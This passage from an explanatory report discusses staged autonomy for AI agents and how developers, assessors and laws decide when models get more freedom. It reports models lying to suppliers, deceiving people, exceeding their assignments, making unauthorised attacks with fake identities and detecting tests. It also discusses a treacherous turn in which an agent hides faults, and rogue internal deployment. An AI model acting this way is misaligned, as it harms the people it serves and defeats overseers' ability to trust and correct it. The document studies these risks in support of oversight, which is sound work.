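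The problem also didn't show in the average, because millions of ordinary miles provide little evidence of what a car will do at a closed freeway. Hundreds of polite emails likewise provide little evidence of how an agent will respond when a supplier offers it a bribe.

Widening autonomy in stages will probably be harder for owners of AI agents than for Waymo. A car has one task, and people usually notice a crash immediately. Waymo's cars also drive many similar miles every day, so evidence accumulates quickly. A shop's agent may negotiate only three supply contracts in a year, and a bad one might look fine until the next winter.

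### When the model changes

A new model introduced between stages may be so much more capable than the old one that evidence about the old one no longer applies. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model found lying to suppliers in Vending-Bench. If the shop's owner had switched to it during the fourth stage, a different agent would have been working under the same card limit and email rules.

Upgrading the model can also widen an agent's autonomy, even if its permissions stay the same. A weak agent allowed to send ten emails a day might produce a few awkward replies, but a much more persuasive one with the same limit might talk a supplier into a deal that the owner would never have approved.

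The safest response is to treat a new model like a new employee and restart at the first stage. But the plan takes 16 months, and developers release new models every few months, so an owner who restarted with every new release would never finish. Keeping the old model would preserve the evidence, but its work would be worse than a newer model's, and the owner could keep it only as long as the developer made it available.

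A compromise is to send the new model back one or two stages and let it catch up faster. The owner could give it the last 200 customer emails and compare its replies with the old agent's. This would take an afternoon and reveal obvious changes in tone or honesty, but not much about how the new model would use $10,000, so the owner should still raise the spending limit slowly.

### Harms that arrive late

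Some harms take longer to appear than a stage lasts. Customers can often dispute a card payment up to 120 days later, but the shop's third stage lasts 84 days. The agent might pass that stage with no complaints, only for its work there to lead to a wave of refunds during the fourth stage, when the owner would be inclined to blame the agent's choice of tasks.

Rare harms are even harder to detect in a trial. If one email in 10,000 tells a customer that it is safe to leave a candle burning overnight, the chance of at least one such email among the trial's 840 is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁴⁰, or about 8%. The owner would probably see no such email during the trial, but at ten emails a day could expect three or four over the next ten years.

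Even Waymo's record is short by this standard. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so ordinary driving would lead to about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. The evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they cause fewer deaths.

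An owner can make up for some of this by counting near misses, which are more common than disasters. A vague answer about burning time is a warning even though it does no damage, and so is an attempt to buy something outside the approved list, even if the bank refuses the payment. But counting near misses helps only with mistakes. An agent that was waiting for a better opportunity, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would avoid near misses and pass every stage until it reached one that gave it that opportunity.

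### Taking a permission back

A withdrawal rule is useful only if the owner can still follow it. When Waymo paused freeway rides, its passengers could take a slower route. After two years, though, the shop's customers might expect answers at midnight, suppliers might know only the agent, and the owner might have forgotten how to set up an advertisement. Cancelling the agent's permissions could then cost the shop more than the misconduct that prompted it, at least in the first month.

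The owner could make withdrawal easier by letting every permission expire after 90 days unless somebody renews it, so that nobody has to decide to revoke it. A dot's website login already works this way on a smaller scale, since it ends when the session does. But renewals are approvals too, and an owner who has renewed the same permission seven times may renew it again without much thought.

A more reliable method is for the owner to practise by switching the agent off for one week every three months and running the shop by hand. The shop makes about $1,000 in a normal week, so if the owner made only half that, the practice would cost about $2,000 a year. If nobody could work out how to order wax that week, the owner would find out while the agent could still be switched back on and asked.

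## Who decides that a system is ready for more freedom?

The owner of the online shop decides what the agent may spend and whom it may email. The company that built the model has already made a bigger decision, that the model is fit for anyone to use, and it usually needs nobody's permission. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that leading developers' safety policies set conditions for halting development or deployment. The developer writes those conditions, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

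A company can also change its safety policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August, after its Astra model came close to the policy's "critical" threshold for computer-security abilities. Revising a rule after an accident is sensible, but a company can just as easily revise a rule that is about to restrict it.

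### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the company scrapped Astra 6.1 because it did badly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more likely than earlier models to deceive people and to exceed its assignment in order to finish a task. These faults are especially bad together, because an agent that exceeds its permissions may then lie about it.

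The next day, OpenAI launched dots, which run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman avoided discussing the shelved model in his speech but later told the audience that OpenAI was investing more in monitoring its agents. OpenAI gave more autonomy to a model it already knew and held back a more capable one that behaved worse, which is roughly how staged autonomy is meant to work.

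However, the older model also had problems. On the day of the *Journal*'s report, UK AISI published tests in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

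Dots work under approval rules, so these results don't show that dots are unsafe. They do reveal a gap in Jain's explanation, which compares GPT-6.1 Astra with earlier models. This comparison can show whether a new model is worse than the last one, but not whether the last one was good enough.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel the release but should not have been the one to decide. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a company further behind might have released the model given the same test results. OpenAI also plans to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, and outsiders have to trust it to fix the faults. Jackson doubts that OpenAI cancelled the release to make its technology sound powerful, though some people will suspect this. One reason for the doubt is that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

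### OpenAI's draft guidelines for safety cases

Also on 28 September, OpenAI published draft guidelines for deciding whether a training run may continue. The guidelines are based on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, meant to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

One claim in a safety case for the shop's agent might be that the agent can't cost the owner more than $500 a month. The evidence would be the limit on its prepaid card, and the assumption would be that the agent can lose money only by spending it. A critic could point out that the agent can email suppliers and promise to buy $20,000 of wax. The owner would then have to restrict the emails or make a weaker claim.

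OpenAI wants safety documentation of this kind before it continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

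*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, describes the proposed process for approving a training run. The team behind the run explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", which the first team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

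If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one of them would notice it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But they would read the same document and work for the same company, so they might all miss the same flaw or feel the same pressure to approve. The dissent report helps with missed flaws because it makes finding them somebody's job. It does less about the pressure to approve, since the dissenter also works for OpenAI.

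Some of the rules depend less on anyone's judgement. If staff fail to acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI would also keep unalterable records of its agents' actions and give auditors enough access to check the safety case. After a serious incident, it would notify the people affected as soon as possible and eventually publish its findings. Under that rule, Australia's government would have heard about the Medicare breach much sooner. But these are OpenAI's own guidelines, which it can change, and it was still putting them into practice when it published them.

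### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's guidelines apply to training because a model can do harm long before its release. Developers first use their strongest models internally, to write code and run experiments. Unreleased models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company might also start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor's training.

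Some developers may soon stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

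Reserving a model for internal use would keep it away from criminals and careless customers. But a spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. An internal model does work close to what a rogue deployment would need most, such as model weights and large numbers of computers. Fewer outsiders would see it misbehave, too. If a dot lies to a customer, the shop's owner can complain publicly, but people outside OpenAI can't do the same about a model they don't know exists.

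An internal model could also widen the gap between its developer and everyone else, since only the developer could use it. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but some employees still feared that executives would put profit first.

### Outside assessors and what they may publish

In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump to "self-police" their development of AI. AsiaOne reports that they agreed to have an independent auditor check their internal controls and to set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let outside researchers work inside their companies.

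EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so evaluators see it on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. It adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

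The first big report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But the report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

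METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out. So readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions, which matters because METR considered much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations. Even so, trusting METR is better than trusting Anthropic's account of itself.

OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

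| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
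| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The programme also offers less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

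If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these rules, an employee who wanted to report that a manager had ignored an alarm might prefer to say nothing. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

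OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions, or any refusal to confirm a fact, limit its conclusions. These rights are useful because readers are less likely to mistake a report for full assurance of safety if it lists its gaps. But the assessors can only criticise, and OpenAI still decides whether to continue a training run.

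### What the law requires

Three American states have laws for the largest AI developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those about the Illinois audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
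| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws limits how long an agent may run or which tasks it may choose, and none requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. California's law does require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into a government website and copies some statistics may fall well short of that.

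The European Union's AI Act has more specific rules on human oversight, but only for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to someone with suitable training and authority. Developers must also take account of people's tendency to trust a machine too much, the weakness behind approval fatigue.

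These rules would not cover an agent that sells candles, but they would apply if the shop used it to choose between job applicants. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows the Californian and European laws, covers the models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model may get around oversight.

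Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

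The draft SAFE AI Act would do more to regulate what happens inside companies. It would place government evaluators there and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then developers may have released several new generations of models.

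Courts may act sooner. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No ruling had been reported by early December. The state could point to the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw weeks before the break-in. OpenAI might reply that nobody had seen agents cooperate on that scale before. If California wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to contain their agents, even without a new law.

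### A wait before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a legal requirement that a developer that has built a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

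The proposed wait is meant to prevent a flawed model from shaping its successor before anyone finds the flaw. OpenAI's experience suggests that the wait is just about long enough for some problems. The company had documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened and told Australia after 83 days. It took more than two months to learn that an agent had made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. The wait would also achieve little unless the developer used it to look for such problems.

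The delay depends on how much work has to stop during the wait. If a developer built a much stronger model every 180 days and did nothing during a wait of 60 to 90 days, each cycle would take 240 to 270 days, a third to a half longer. The real delay would probably be shorter, because staff could prepare data and computers or keep working with the older model.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit. The charge has some basis. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would add little to its burden, while a smaller rival would have to start from nothing. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so several of the largest companies might welcome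 such rules.

But the waiting period could hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals. If "much stronger" means stronger than any other company's model, the leading company would have to wait, giving the others time to catch up. If it means stronger than the developer's own last model, companies that were behind would also have to wait, and the leaders would keep more of their advantage. Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's objection by choosing the first definition and exempting small developers from the most expensive rules.

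### Why developers might skip a stage

Competition can push even a cautious developer to move faster than it thinks wise. Suppose two companies are about to launch similar agents, and each can either complete a three-month trial or skip it. These invented figures are what each would earn:

| | Rival completes the trial | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company completes the trial | $10 billion | $6 billion |
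| Company skips it | $13 billion | $9 billion |

A company earns $3 billion more by skipping the trial, whatever its rival does. But if both skip it, each earns $1 billion less than if both had completed it, because accidents put customers off. A fine of more than $3 billion would make completing the trial more profitable than skipping it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would make almost no difference.

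The same pressure affects customers. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that people will take the human out of the loop once the human no longer contributes anything. A careful candle shop owner may lose sales to a rival whose agent answers shoppers at midnight without approval. This could go on for months before the rival's agent makes a serious mistake, if it ever does.

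A company can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its training. But OpenAI also argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not decided where to set the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

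Under a shared rule, neither company in the example above would lose customers to the other by completing the trial, but each would still have a reason to cheat. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore calls for voluntary cooperation and for governments to change companies' incentives and help them monitor one another. Liability for the harm agents cause would also help, if courts awarded enough to outweigh the profit from launching early. An American law would not bind foreign developers, so some competitive pressure would remain without an international agreement.

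Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating, which is difficult because training happens in private. Embedded assessors could help even if a company redacts most of their technical evidence, because they would only need to report whether the company had completed the trial.
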